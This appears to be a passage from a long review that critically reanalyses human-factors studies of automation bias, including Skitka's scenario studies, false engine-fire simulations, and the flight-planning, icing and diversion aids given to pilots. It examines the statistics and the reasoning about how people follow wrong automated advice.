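Another 69 students answered questions about a car, and 61 about a nuclear power plant. The averages were close to zero in all three studies. The last two columns below are calculated from Skitka's averages and standard deviations (SD).

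| Scenario | Students | Average score (SD) | Choices that followed the computer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | 0.01 (0.35) | 50.5% | 46% to 55% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 (0.51) | 49.5% | 43% to 56% |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 (0.63) | 52% | 44% to 60% |

These intervals rule out a strong general preference for the computer, at least on paper. Two groups with opposite preferences could still average zero, and in the aircraft study the most common individual scores were −0.33 and +0.33. Skitka took this as a sign that some students systematically preferred the gauges and others the computer.

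A simpler explanation for those two peaks is that the students there may always have followed the more reliable source and differed only in how they broke ties. The computer and the gauges were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. If a student always followed the more reliable source, the other 12 choices would cancel out, and the average would depend only on the ties. Choosing the computer in every tie would give an average of 6/18, or +0.33, while choosing the gauges in every tie would give −0.33.

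This fits Skitka's other results for the aircraft scenario. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the nearest airport made no difference. When the sources were equally reliable, students favored the computer very slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

She also gave the students personality questionnaires. In each study, a different trait correlated weakly (0.26 or 0.27) with following the computer: closed-mindedness, intolerance of ambiguity and a preference for order. All three concern a desire for definite answers, so the results may not be due to chance alone. But with so many traits tested, one weak correlation per study is poor evidence that a certain type of person is prone to automation bias.

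### A preference for doing something

In the aircraft scenario, both sources called for turning off an engine, so it could not show a preference for action. The car and nuclear scenarios could show one because one source indicated a serious problem and the other indicated none. The computer indicated the problem for some students, and the gauges did for others.

The car scenario took place late in the evening. One source indicated that the engine had lost oil pressure and was overheating, so the driver should stop at once. The other indicated that the engine was fine. The driver was either in a safe, familiar neighbourhood or in a part of town known to be unsafe.

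Students tended to follow whichever source recommended stopping. When that source was the computer and both sources were equally reliable, they chose to stop about 59% to 66% of the time, depending on the level of reliability. The preference was clear in the safe neighbourhood and disappeared in the unsafe one.

In the nuclear scenario, the student played a shift supervisor deciding whether to shut down a reactor that might be overheating. An emergency shutdown would dump thousands of gallons of water into the core and could cut off electricity to thousands of people for hours. Failing to shut down an overheating reactor would either release harmful radioactivity or pose no threat to health. The reliabilities were 80% or 90%, which makes eight different questions. Skitka's report gives the number as 18, but her statistics fit eight, so the 18 was probably carried over from the other studies.

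Students chose the shutdown about 68% of the time when the computer recommended it and 69% when the gauges indicated it. The preference was much stronger when radioactivity could escape, but it was significant even when there was no threat to health.

Skitka calls this an action bias, because some students acted on the less reliable source. But reliability alone does not determine the best choice. Suppose that the car's computer is right 80% of the time and recommends stopping, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and look normal. If the engine was equally likely to be failing or sound beforehand, and the two sources err independently, the odds of a failing engine are:

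(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.44, or a probability of about 31%

A 31% chance of ruining the engine is a good reason to stop in a safe neighbourhood, even though the better source shows no fault. Stopping in a dangerous one could be worse than losing the engine. The students were more willing to stop in the safe neighbourhood, as we would expect if they were weighing the consequences. The preference for shutting down the reactor even when health was not at risk is harder to judge, because the scenario did not say how badly overheating would damage the plant. To separate a bias towards action from ordinary prudence, the researchers would have had to assign points or money to each outcome.

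The false engine fire that pilots faced alone in the mini-ACFS was more like the car and nuclear scenarios than the aircraft one, because a message indicated that urgent action was needed while the other instruments gave no reason to act. The aircraft scenario, where students chose most consistently by reliability, is therefore the least useful guide to what those pilots did.

A preference for action also can't explain every false directive that students followed in W/PANES. When three gauges were in the red and the AMA named the wrong button, both the gauges and the AMA indicated that a button press was needed. If students followed those directives as often as directives to act when nothing was wrong, the preference probably contributed little. We can't make this comparison because Skitka reports only the total number of commission errors.

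### From no preference to not looking

Skitka's main conclusion was that people who follow false directives in W/PANES or a cockpit have failed to look at the other readings. She inferred this by ruling out the alternative, that they see the gauge readings but discount them. People who discount the gauges should favour the computer even when they can see both, and the students in the scenario studies did not. She found her conclusion encouraging because designers can make the gauges more prominent and trainers can teach people to check them.

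The scenario studies could not test whether people failed to look at the gauges, because every student read what the gauges showed and the experimenters made sure each one understood it. The studies instead tested whether students discounted that information. The conclusion that people followed false directives because they did not look depends on there being no other explanation, but two of the three studies found evidence that a preference for action could explain it.

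The conclusion is fairly plausible for the students who did the W/PANES task. They knew that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so if they had seen a contradiction, they would have had no good reason to side with the AMA. But an instruction to check should help people who simply forget to look, and in the crew experiment the students who learned that they must verify every directive did not make significantly fewer commission errors. Perhaps they ignored the instruction or couldn't keep checking while tracking.

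The scenario studies' conclusion is much less certain for pilots. The studies gave exact reliabilities for both sources, but people would normally discount evidence while judging how reliable it is. A pilot who sees a normal engine temperature might think that the sensor has burned through, or that the fire has not yet spread to it. Participants who were told that the temperature gauge is right 90% of the time and the message 80% had no chance to make this mistake, but nobody gives a pilot those numbers.

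The repeated questions probably also encouraged careful comparison. Little changed between them except two percentages and the level of risk, so students could easily see that they were supposed to compare the percentages. In a cockpit, the fire warning is conspicuous, while the normal gauges look as they always do. The pilot has to remember which gauges matter, find them and interpret them while flying the aircraft. The students also had no deadline, and those who chose sensibly may choose quite differently with an alarm sounding.

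Skitka recognised part of this problem and asked for studies in W/PANES, the mini-ACFS or a full flight simulation to test whether the preference for action also occurs in more realistic settings. Her explanation for commission errors needs the same test. Experimenters could vary how prominent the contrary readings are while the pilot has to fly, and record whether the pilot looks at them before acting.

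### False memories and the role of attention

Mosier and colleagues found that most pilots remembered signs of fire that matched the message but had not appeared in the simulator. This is hard to explain if the pilots simply didn't look at the gauges or discounted them. Pilots who had not looked might be expected to say that the message was enough or that they had no time to check, while those who had discounted the gauges would remember normal readings and explain why they seemed untrustworthy.

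If the pilots invented these signs of a fire afterwards, they may have acted without checking the gauges. But if they misread the gauges because they expected a fire, the automation affected how they interpreted the other information, and Skitka was too optimistic when she wrote that automated information "does not literally bias how people process other information".

The scenario studies could hardly have detected this kind of misreading, because they described engine 1 as normal in a sentence that needed no interpretation. A row of moving gauges leaves room for error, especially for someone who glances at it for half a second and expects to see a fire.

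Mosier later described two standards for judgements in a cockpit. Correspondence means that a judgement matches the physical facts, and coherence means that the information behind it is consistent. She argues that coherence can help a pilot reach correspondence, but that achieving it takes analysis rather than intuition. The false memories show that consistent information can still be wrong, because a remembered high temperature fitted the fire message even though there was no high temperature and no fire.

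Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered a broader explanation in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring automation too little. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. In their model, errors arise from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation, so neither a careless operator nor a badly designed alert is enough to explain them.

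Pilots may have looked at the gauges without paying full attention to them. A pilot who is thinking about the shutdown procedure may look at the temperature gauge without registering that the reading is normal. An eye-movement recording would still show that the pilot had checked the gauge. This could explain why pilots neglected contrary readings, and also some of their false memories, without assuming that they weighed the evidence and deliberately sided with the computer.

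This explanation fits too many outcomes. Inattention can account for a pilot who never looks, one who looks briefly and one who looks but misses the contradiction. Testing it requires predicting which situations will cause more errors. The review found that competing manual tasks make people complacent, so if commission errors have the same source, giving pilots less to do should reduce them. Even then, missing and incorrect advice may cause partly different problems. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested the two separately in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*.

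According to the review, automation bias affects both novices and experts, and neither training nor instructions can prevent it. But training about the bias did reduce the Chicago students' commission errors.

### How much checking is enough?

Terms such as "bias" and "complacency" imply that people should have checked more. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that nobody can call a person complacent without first working out how often an ideal monitor would check. Every look at one instrument takes time from the others, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some events.

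In a 2000 paper, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki also warned that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. The aviation psychologist Earl Wiener had already asked, in the title of a paper he gave in 1981, whether complacency was a useful term for air safety.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to supply the missing standard. The model covers a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and rates the efficiency of each way of dividing attention among them. The most efficient strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored less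 efficiently than they could have, though they became more efficient as the session went on.

The paper argues that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency. That seems reasonable if complacency means relaxing as trust builds up, because monitoring should then get worse over time. The model is evidence against the usual explanation for the participants' poor monitoring, but they still fell short of the best strategy.

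No such standard exists for the experiments on false directives. In Skitka's first student experiment, the AMA gave 94 directives and six were wrong, so checking a directive had about a 6% chance of preventing an error. Each check took perhaps a second away from the tracking task. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much tracking accuracy a student should give up for one more correct response, which the instructions did not specify. The students' behaviour is harder to defend given their own estimate afterwards that about 18% of the directives had been wrong, which would have made checking three times as useful.

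Aerossurance also reports that Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed replacing the idea of complacency with two more specific ones: failing to perceive a risk, and perceiving it but deciding to accept it. In a cockpit, the first would describe a pilot who does not realise that a fire message can be false, and the second a pilot who knows that it can but thinks that waiting is more dangerous. Better training about false alarms could help the first pilot but would do little for the second, whose decision depends on how the danger of waiting compares with the danger of acting on a false message.

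### When is a fire message enough?

In an invented example of that comparison, a pilot sees a fire message and, before checking anything else, considers a real fire and a false alarm equally likely. Five other signs each appear in 90% of real fires and 5% of false alarms. The pilot checks for all five and finds none.

A given sign is missing in 10% of real fires and 95% of false alarms. Each missing sign therefore divides the odds of a fire by 9.5 (0.95 / 0.10). If the signs are independent, so that one can fail to appear in a real fire without making the others any more likely to fail, the pilot can count all five:

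Odds against a fire = 9.5⁵ ≈ 77,000 to 1

If all five displays depend on one sensor, they will all read normal when that sensor misses a fire. Five normal readings are then no stronger evidence against a fire than one, and the probability of a fire is still about 9.5%.

Real instruments probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a small shared weakness matters a great deal. Suppose that 2% of real fires disable all five signs at once, for example by burning through shared wiring, and that the signs are otherwise independent. The probability of a fire is then about 2.5%, roughly 2,000 times higher than with fully independent signs. The result also depends on how far the pilot trusted the message to begin with:

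| Relationship between the five missing signs | Chance of fire if it was 50% after the message | Chance of fire if it was 90% after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0013% | 0.012% |
| Independent, except that 2% of fires disable all five | 2.5% | 19% |
| All from one sensor | 9.5% | 49% |

A pilot who trusts the fire message and suspects that the gauges share a sensor could therefore see five normal readings and still think a fire is about as likely as not. An experimenter who knows that the message is false might record this as discounting the evidence, but the conclusion would be correct given the pilot's assumptions.

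The pilot also has to compare the harm from two possible mistakes. Shutting down a healthy engine on a twin-engine airliner removes half of its available thrust, though the aircraft can normally fly on the other engine. Leaving a burning engine running could destroy the aircraft. If those are the only two options, shutting down is the better choice when:

Harm of leaving a burning engine running / harm of shutting down a healthy one > odds against a fire

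Suppose that leaving a burning engine running is 20 times as harmful as shutting down a healthy one, and that a fire is initially as likely as not. If the five missing signs all come from one sensor, the odds against a fire are 9.5 to 1, so the pilot should shut down the engine. If 2% of fires disable all the signs, the odds are about 39 to 1, so the pilot should leave it running. If the signs are fully independent, a shutdown makes sense only if leaving a burning engine running is more than 77,000 times as harmful.

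Pilots can also leave the engine running for a few seconds while they check the gauges, though a real fire could do more damage in that time. Checking is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. With a single shared sensor and a harm ratio of 20, the pilot should shut down the engine even if every gauge is normal, so skipping the check is reasonable and isn't evidence of bias. If the signs are independent, five normal readings should lead the pilot to leave the engine running, and skipping the check to save a few seconds is a serious risk.

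Whether the real pilots responded reasonably therefore depends on how independent the engine indications are, how often fire messages are false and how much harm a short delay does at that point in the flight. The experiment did not measure any of these. Aviation Today reports that the pilots later said a message alone was not enough. By that standard, the gauges should have changed their decision. Defending the shutdowns as reasonable means arguing that the pilots acted on a better rule than the one they later gave, which is true if the indications share a sensor and a burning engine is 20 times as harmful as a lost one.

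## Pilots using flight-planning and icing aids

Every pilot in the 1998 fire experiment had the same automation, so the results could not show whether pilots make fewer errors with an aid that decides less for them. Other researchers varied how much the aid decided, in experiments on planning a route around storms and on handling ice during an approach to land. The icing work also included a group of pilots with no aid, unlike the Ames experiments with pilots.

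### A computer that proposes a route

Pilots often have to change their route after takeoff, for example to avoid a storm. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a desktop program for this task. One screen showed a map with weather and routes, and the other showed the turbulence, fuel and arrival time for each route. The pilots came from eight airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

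The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the flight-planning aid. With the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on waypoints, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. With the constraints version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also proposed a route, unprompted, at the start of each case. All three groups had access to the same weather data. The experiment compared ways of using a computer and had no unaided group.

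Each pilot worked through four cases. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio met scattered thunderstorms, some reaching 43,000 feet, above the aircraft's 33,000-foot limit. The automatic version proposed an eastern route between two severe storms, although a western route was better. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it did not allow for the storms growing and closing the gap.

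Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten with the constraints version and one of the ten who sketched their own routes. Layton and colleagues conclude that a system's design can "induce" 40% of pilots to select a poor plan. That is too strong, since one pilot in ten chose the same poor route without any proposal. The difference between four pilots and one could also easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.30). Even when the two groups whose computers could propose routes are combined, the difference between seven of 20 and one of ten is not significant (p ≈ 0.21).

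The first case provides much firmer evidence that proposals influence pilots. The storm had an obvious way round to the north, and 18 of the 20 pilots whose computers could propose a route flew the computer's version of it, compared with two of the ten who sketched routes (p ≈ 0.0003). Six of the other eight who sketched stayed farther from the storm. The computer's route was reasonable, however, so accepting it was not an error. The experiment is strong evidence that pilots tend to adopt a computer's proposals, but weak evidence that they adopt bad ones.

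The proposals also helped. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south, into headwinds that three of them had not checked. Their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than the northern one. Of the other 20 pilots, 19 went north. In the San Antonio case, one pilot who sketched flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than he would have on the western route.

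### Looking at alternatives and still accepting the proposal

The researchers counted the pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction, such as both north and south of a storm:

| Case | Sketching (of 10) | Constraints (of 10) | Automatic (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Line of storms, reasonable proposal | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Headwinds to the south, good proposal | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Scattered storms, poor proposal | 5 | 3 | 9 |
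| 4. Isolated storm, reasonable proposal | 6 | 5 | 9 |

A proposal from the computer did not always stop pilots from exploring other routes. In the San Antonio case, pilots with the automatic version explored the most. The comparison probably overstates how much they explored, because the computer had already shown them one route and they needed only one more to count as exploring.

Nine of those ten pilots explored more than one direction, and four of the ten accepted the poor route, so at least three of those four had worked out an alternative first. This is hard to reconcile with Skitka's view that people follow false directives because they fail to look at other information. Several pilots produced the western route but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third. They then accepted the computer's route without considering how the storms around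 it might develop. One of them told the researchers afterwards that he preferred the western route, and the pilot who had sketched the eastern route for himself agreed.

Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for this behaviour. In their account of the first case, pilots sketching a northern route had to zoom in and choose the next leg from a waypoint near the storm. One option passed close to the forecast storm, which prompted pilots to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine, and never faced that choice. If this account is right, a designer could prompt the same question by having the computer offer several routes for comparison.

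The San Antonio result has two other limitations. Every pilot did the cases in the same order, so the automatic group had already received two sound proposals, which may have raised their trust in the next one. The pilots also had time to compare routes at a desk, unlike a pilot facing a fire message. The experiment supports the Ames finding that experienced pilots can accept wrong advice, but it is weak evidence of how they respond to an alert that seems to require immediate action.

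The researchers found no apparent relationship between performance and the amount or type of flying experience. With ten pilots for each version, they would probably have noticed only a strong relationship.

### Why ice on the tail needs a different response

Ice changes the shape of an aircraft's surfaces and disturbs the airflow over them. Dow (2005), writing about turboprop aircraft in *Flight Safety Digest*, notes that most icing encounters require little more than turning on the ice protection and finding an ice-free altitude. A few have led to stalls and loss of control.

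A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Ice makes the wing stall at a shallower angle, and therefore at a higher speed than the pilot expects. Pilots usually recover by lowering the nose and adding power.

The tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, normally pushes down to balance the aircraft. If ice makes it stall, the tail rises and the nose drops. This often happens when the pilot lowers the flaps for landing, because the flaps change the angle at which air reaches the tail. The pilot then has to pull the nose up and raise the flaps, and on some aircraft reduce power. Treating a tailplane stall as a wing stall, or the reverse, can therefore make the problem worse.

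Pilots may have little to help them tell the two apart. An aircraft often shakes before a stall, but this shaking, called a buffet, does not always reveal its cause. AOPA's *FAA issues SAIB for stall warnings in icing conditions* reports that in some accidents pilots felt a shudder and blamed ice on the engine or propeller when the wing was about to stall. Pilots also can't see the tailplane. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, surveyed regional airline pilots, and 93% of respondents said that looking for ice was their main way of detecting it. Only 386 of 6,407 pilots replied, so the exact share is uncertain, but the result suggests that many pilots depend on a check that can't reveal ice on the tail.

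The survey was part of a University of Illinois project to build an aid that would measure how ice affected the aircraft's handling and inform the crew. According to the University of Illinois Distributed Museum's *Smart Ice Management System*, the project closed after its funding ran out in 2003. Its researchers had to decide how much the aid should tell pilots to do. A status display shows where the ice is and leaves the response to the pilot. A command display recommends a response, which saves the pilot a step but also removes a chance to notice that something is wrong.

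### Wrong advice compared with no advice

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested both displays with 27 commercial pilots in a simulator that moved and shook. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Each flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time.

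The results below combine the two displays:

| Outcome | No aid | Accurate advice | Inaccurate advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early buffet | 20.56% | 7.87% | 73.61% |
| Stall | 30.00% | 18.08% | 88.89% |

Stalls were more common than early buffets in all three columns, so some stalls must have occurred without an early buffet.

This experiment is much better evidence of harm than the 1998 one because it included pilots without an aid. Unlike commission errors, stalls can happen with or without an aid, so Sarter and Schroeder could compare the groups directly. Pilots with inaccurate advice stalled about three times as often as pilots without an aid, so the advice probably caused many of those stalls.

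The number of pilots is small, but the difference in stall rates between unaided pilots and those with inaccurate advice is significant even under a very cautious test. If each pilot's approaches all ended the same way, giving only one independent result per pilot, the rates would correspond to stalls by about three of nine unaided pilots and 16 of 18 pilots with inaccurate advice (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.006). The benefit of accurate advice would not be significant under the same test, with stalls by about three of 18 pilots compared with three of nine unaided pilots.

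### Was the icing aid better than nothing?

The stall rates also allow a rough estimate of how accurate the aid would have to be to do more good than harm. If *a* is the share of approaches with accurate advice, the aid breaks even when:

18.08*a* + 88.89(1 − *a*) = 30.00

*a* = (88.89 − 30.00) / (88.89 − 18.08) ≈ 0.83

On these figures, an aid that was right 70% of the time would raise the stall rate from 30% to about 39%. This assumes that the aid's overall accuracy would not change how pilots respond to each piece of advice.

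The baseline may be too low, however. Its two percentages correspond exactly to 37 and 54 of 180 approaches, the total flown by the nine unaided pilots, including 36 without ice. The percentages for inaccurate advice correspond to 53 and 64 of 72 approaches, or four for each of the 18 pilots with an aid. If all 72 were icy, the comparison is between icy approaches and a mixture of icy and ice-free ones. Assuming nobody stalled without ice, the unaided pilots stalled on 54 of 144 icy approaches, or 37.5%. The break-even accuracy would then fall to about 73%, and the aid would have come close to breaking even. Inaccurate advice would still have more than doubled the stall rate.

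Following the advice may sometimes have been reasonable. Wing and tailplane ice were equally common, so a pilot who could not tell them apart would do better trusting an aid that was right 70% of the time than guessing. But the unaided pilots avoided a stall on well over half of the icy approaches, so the simulator gave them some useful cues. Pilots given inaccurate advice had the same cues but avoided a stall only 11% of the time. They may have stopped looking for the cues, or noticed the conflict with the advice too late to recover.

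These results support the Ames finding that pilots follow wrong directives, and add evidence that following them leaves pilots worse off than having no directive. They can't establish how often this happens on airline flights. The pilots received wrong advice on nearly a third of approaches, so they had far more reason to doubt it than airline pilots have to doubt a fire warning. But ice on the tail is much harder to check than an engine's temperature.

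### Status or command?

Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was especially harmful on the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The command display recommends an action, which a pilot can carry out without judging where the ice is. If the display instead reports ice on the tail, the pilot still has to work out the right response and may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as it should.

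Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, would still consider a command display for an urgent problem such as a stall, where a fast response may be worth the risk of an occasional wrong one. They prefer a status display when the pilot has more time or a wrong action would be very dangerous. This advice does not settle which display would suit an engine fire warning, which is both urgent and dangerous to get wrong.

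The Ames researchers did not compare a message that only reported a fire with one that also recommended a shutdown, so their pilots' errors are not evidence for or against command displays.

### Showing the aid's confidence

An aid that is right 70% of the time may be very reliable on one approach and little better than a guess on the next. Pilots who know only its average accuracy can't tell which advice to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would use an icing aid better if they could see its confidence level at each moment. According to Taylor, in a presentation on trust in automation, the display showed the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

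Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the icing aid's overall reliability, and the other half also had a continuously updated display of its confidence. Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working.

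The improvement does not prove that the other pilots were biased, because they may have made sensible decisions with less information. In an invented example, an aid is right 90% of the time when its confidence is high and 50% when it is low, and each happens on half of approaches. A pilot's own judgement is right 65% of the time. If the pilot knows only that the aid averages 70%, the best simple policy is to follow it every time. If the aid also displays its confidence, the pilot can follow it when confidence is high and rely on personal judgement when it is low, and will be right 77.5% of the time.

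The reversals provide evidence about recovering from an error, which the false engine fire could not. If the aircraft handles worse after a pilot responds to ice, the pilot has an immediate sign that the response was wrong. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine gets no such sign, because the lack of a fire afterwards could mean either that the shutdown worked or that there was never a fire. A confidence display might help a pilot decide whether to shut down the engine, but the icing results are not evidence that it would help the pilot recognise a mistaken shutdown later.

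McGuirl and Sarter did not reproduce the larger harm from command displays, but a study of 30 pilots could miss a moderate difference, so the two kinds of display may not be equally safe. Their participants were also instructors, who may have been better at recognising bad advice than the pilots in the earlier experiment. However, the earlier finding was based on nine pilots with each display, so the evidence for preferring status displays is weaker than the evidence that inaccurate advice causes stalls.

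## Later replications and tests of newer cockpit aids

Nobody appears to have closely repeated the false engine fire with airline pilots since the Ames programme ended. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned airline pilots to face the same planted failures alone or in two-person crews either, a comparison that Ames never made.

Later writers rely on the original results. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI tools for selecting job candidates, describes the comparison of crews with individuals as a flight simulation study and concludes that teamwork is not a suitable remedy for automation bias. The participants in that comparison were students doing the W/PANES task.

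The later experiments test the original findings only loosely, because they used different faults, newer aids or participants who were not pilots. They can show whether the same kinds of error occur in other settings, but not whether nearly every pilot would still shut down the engine.

### Conflicting information under time pressure

Mosier and colleagues also ran the largest of these experiments with pilots, reported in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Mosier, Sethi et al., 2007). They gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios. In each one, the pilots looked up information until they could diagnose the problem and decide what to do. The researchers could therefore measure how much information each pilot looked at, whereas the 1998 experiment had relied on the pilots' unreliable memories.

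Time pressure strongly reduced the amount of information the pilots looked up and the accuracy of their diagnoses. The effect was worse when some of the information conflicted. Pilots in a hurry apparently could not use the conflict as a cue to look further. This is more direct evidence than Skitka's written scenarios that pilots may make mistakes because they stop looking, although time pressure could also have harmed their reasoning about what they did see.

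The researchers were surprised that it made no difference whether the first information came from automation or another source. Pilots who treat a computer's message as a substitute for looking should search less after an automated cue than after a cue such as a colleague's report. If half the pilots had received each kind of cue, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2 / 46.5)). Giving every pilot both kinds would probably have made it more sensitive. A large effect of automation is therefore unlikely in this task, but a small one is quite possible.

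One reading is that pilots tend to settle on the first explanation they receive, whatever its source. If so, some of what the Ames researchers called automation bias is a more general habit, which shows up around computers because computers now provide most of the first cues. But looking up information for a scenario is very different from hearing a fire warning while flying an aircraft, and the source may matter more in flight.

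The pilots' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and the more confident pilots had looked at less information. They may have stopped looking early because they were confident, or the less confident pilots may have found reasons for doubt by looking further. Either way, asking pilots how sure they are would be a poor way to check a diagnosis.

*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) describes a similar pattern in pilots who received false satellite navigation data. They tended to look for evidence that supported their first explanation of the problem, which was often wrong. Some decided that the airspeed indicator had failed and started the wrong procedure, ignoring correct readings elsewhere in the cockpit.

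Pilots may also have good reasons for preferring one source. In *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, 108 airline, corporate and private pilots answered a questionnaire about conflicting information they had encountered in flight. The most common conflict was about weather, typically between a certified system in the instrument panel and an uncertified app on a tablet. Most pilots acted on the certified system. Their stated reasons were that they trusted it, that their training and the rules required them to use it, and that it indicated the more hazardous situation.

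The last reason resembles the preference for action in Skitka's car and reactor scenarios, this time among pilots. All three reasons could apply to a fire message. However, the answers are self-reports, and both sources in the typical conflict were electronic, so the answers don't show how pilots choose between a computer's diagnosis and a raw engine reading.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

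Pilots in the 1998 study faced both missing alerts and a false directive, but the events differed so much that comparing their error rates reveals little about which kind of failure is worse. In 2015, Wickens and colleagues compared the two directly in a simulation where participants controlled an industrial-style process and diagnosed its faults. An aid gave perfect advice for several trials, then failed without warning, giving one group wrong advice and another group none. A control group worked without the aid throughout.

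Wickens and colleagues point out that in earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice, people did not expect the two kinds of error equally. They therefore used only the first failure after a reliable run, when neither group was likely to expect one. The students in Skitka's study, by contrast, encountered six failures of each kind and could learn during the session what to watch for.

When the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster, more accurate and less demanding. Wrong advice and missing advice both partly reversed these gains, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Participants who lost the aid took longer but were only modestly less accurate.

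This difference is a good reason to report omission and commission errors separately, since a combined error rate would hide it. It is weaker evidence that the two have different psychological causes. In an invented example, people accept the aid's diagnosis without checking for half of all faults and diagnose the other half themselves with 80% accuracy. If the aid is always wrong, they get 40% right. If it gives no diagnosis, they must diagnose every fault themselves and can still get close to 80% right. The same habit of relying on the aid therefore produces very different error rates.

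Missing advice could also do more harm in a cockpit than it did in this task. Someone who expects a diagnosis can notice when none appears, but a pilot whose computer has misloaded an altitude gets no such cue.

### A false airspeed and a false warning

The later test with airline crews most similar to the false engine fire comes from another NASA centre, Langley in Virginia. In *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues had twelve US crews fly a full-motion Boeing 737-800 simulator. During one climb, the researchers simulated a blockage in the left pitot tube, a probe that measures air pressure to determine airspeed. The captain's display showed a false rise in airspeed, and an overspeed warning sounded continuously. A pilot who believed the warning would slow an aircraft that was not flying too fast.

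The right-hand display still showed the correct speed. After about ten seconds, the aircraft also displayed a message that the two airspeeds disagreed. The 1998 pilots had no such automated alert to the conflict they faced.

Each crew faced the airspeed fault once and a hydraulic leak once. They handled one with standard displays and electronic checklists, and the other with shorter checklists and diagrams of the affected systems. Six crews faced the airspeed fault with the standard displays and six with the new ones. The new diagram for that fault identified the captain's reading as unreliable.

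Etherington and colleagues report that the new displays and checklists significantly improved the crews' responses to the failures. But they always used the standard displays for the first failure and the new ones for the second, so practice could explain part of the improvement. All twelve crews also heard the same false warning. The experiment tested whether better displays help crews resolve conflicting information, not how often a false warning misleads them.

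The researchers also tried blocked probes in simulators of two recently certified aircraft, whose computers compare several airspeed readings and use the majority value. In one, after the third probe failed, a caution message indicated that the standby airspeed had failed, although it was the only correct reading left. The automation stayed engaged and followed the false speed. In a descent it kept adding power, which took the aircraft past its design limits. A crew checking the caution against the main displays would have found that the two agreed, because the same fault affected both.

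### A diversion aid that ignored traffic

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports the best recent test of whether a computer's advice leads professional pilots to overlook something. Zhang, Feger and colleagues gave 32 pilots from four German airlines a tablet aid for choosing an airport when a flight cannot reach its destination. The pilots had a median of 2,500 flight hours, and all but two were first officers. Each flew alone in a desktop simulation of an Airbus A320.

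The researchers assigned eight pilots to each of four versions of the aid. One recommended up to three airports. Another made no recommendations but highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, at nearby airports throughout the flight. A third highlighted problems in normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency. The control version showed the same kinds of information in a table, without highlights or recommendations. Zhang and colleagues call the aid AI, but it ranked airports with a hand-tuned scoring formula and used no machine learning.

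The planted error came in the third and last scenario. A power cut had closed Hamburg, the destination, and the aid recommended nearby Hanover without accounting for the many other aircraft that would be heading there. The researchers had told the pilots that the aid considered only what the table showed, and had encouraged them to think more widely. Any pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of capacity.

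| Version of the aid | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between six pilots and one is statistically significant in Zhang and colleagues' one-sided test (p = 0.02) and in a two-sided test (p ≈ 0.04). But they compared three versions with the control, and correcting the one-sided p-value for three comparisons raises it to about 0.06. Their estimate that recommendations made the error six times as likely has a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39.

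The right-hand column weakens the case a little further. Two of the seven control pilots who avoided Hanover did so because Berlin was closer, not because they had thought of traffic. The test of whether recommendations made pilots overlook the traffic therefore compares five of eight with two of eight, and the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.31). But a pilot who had already chosen Berlin had no need to consider traffic at Hanover, so this count may underestimate how many control pilots would have thought of it.

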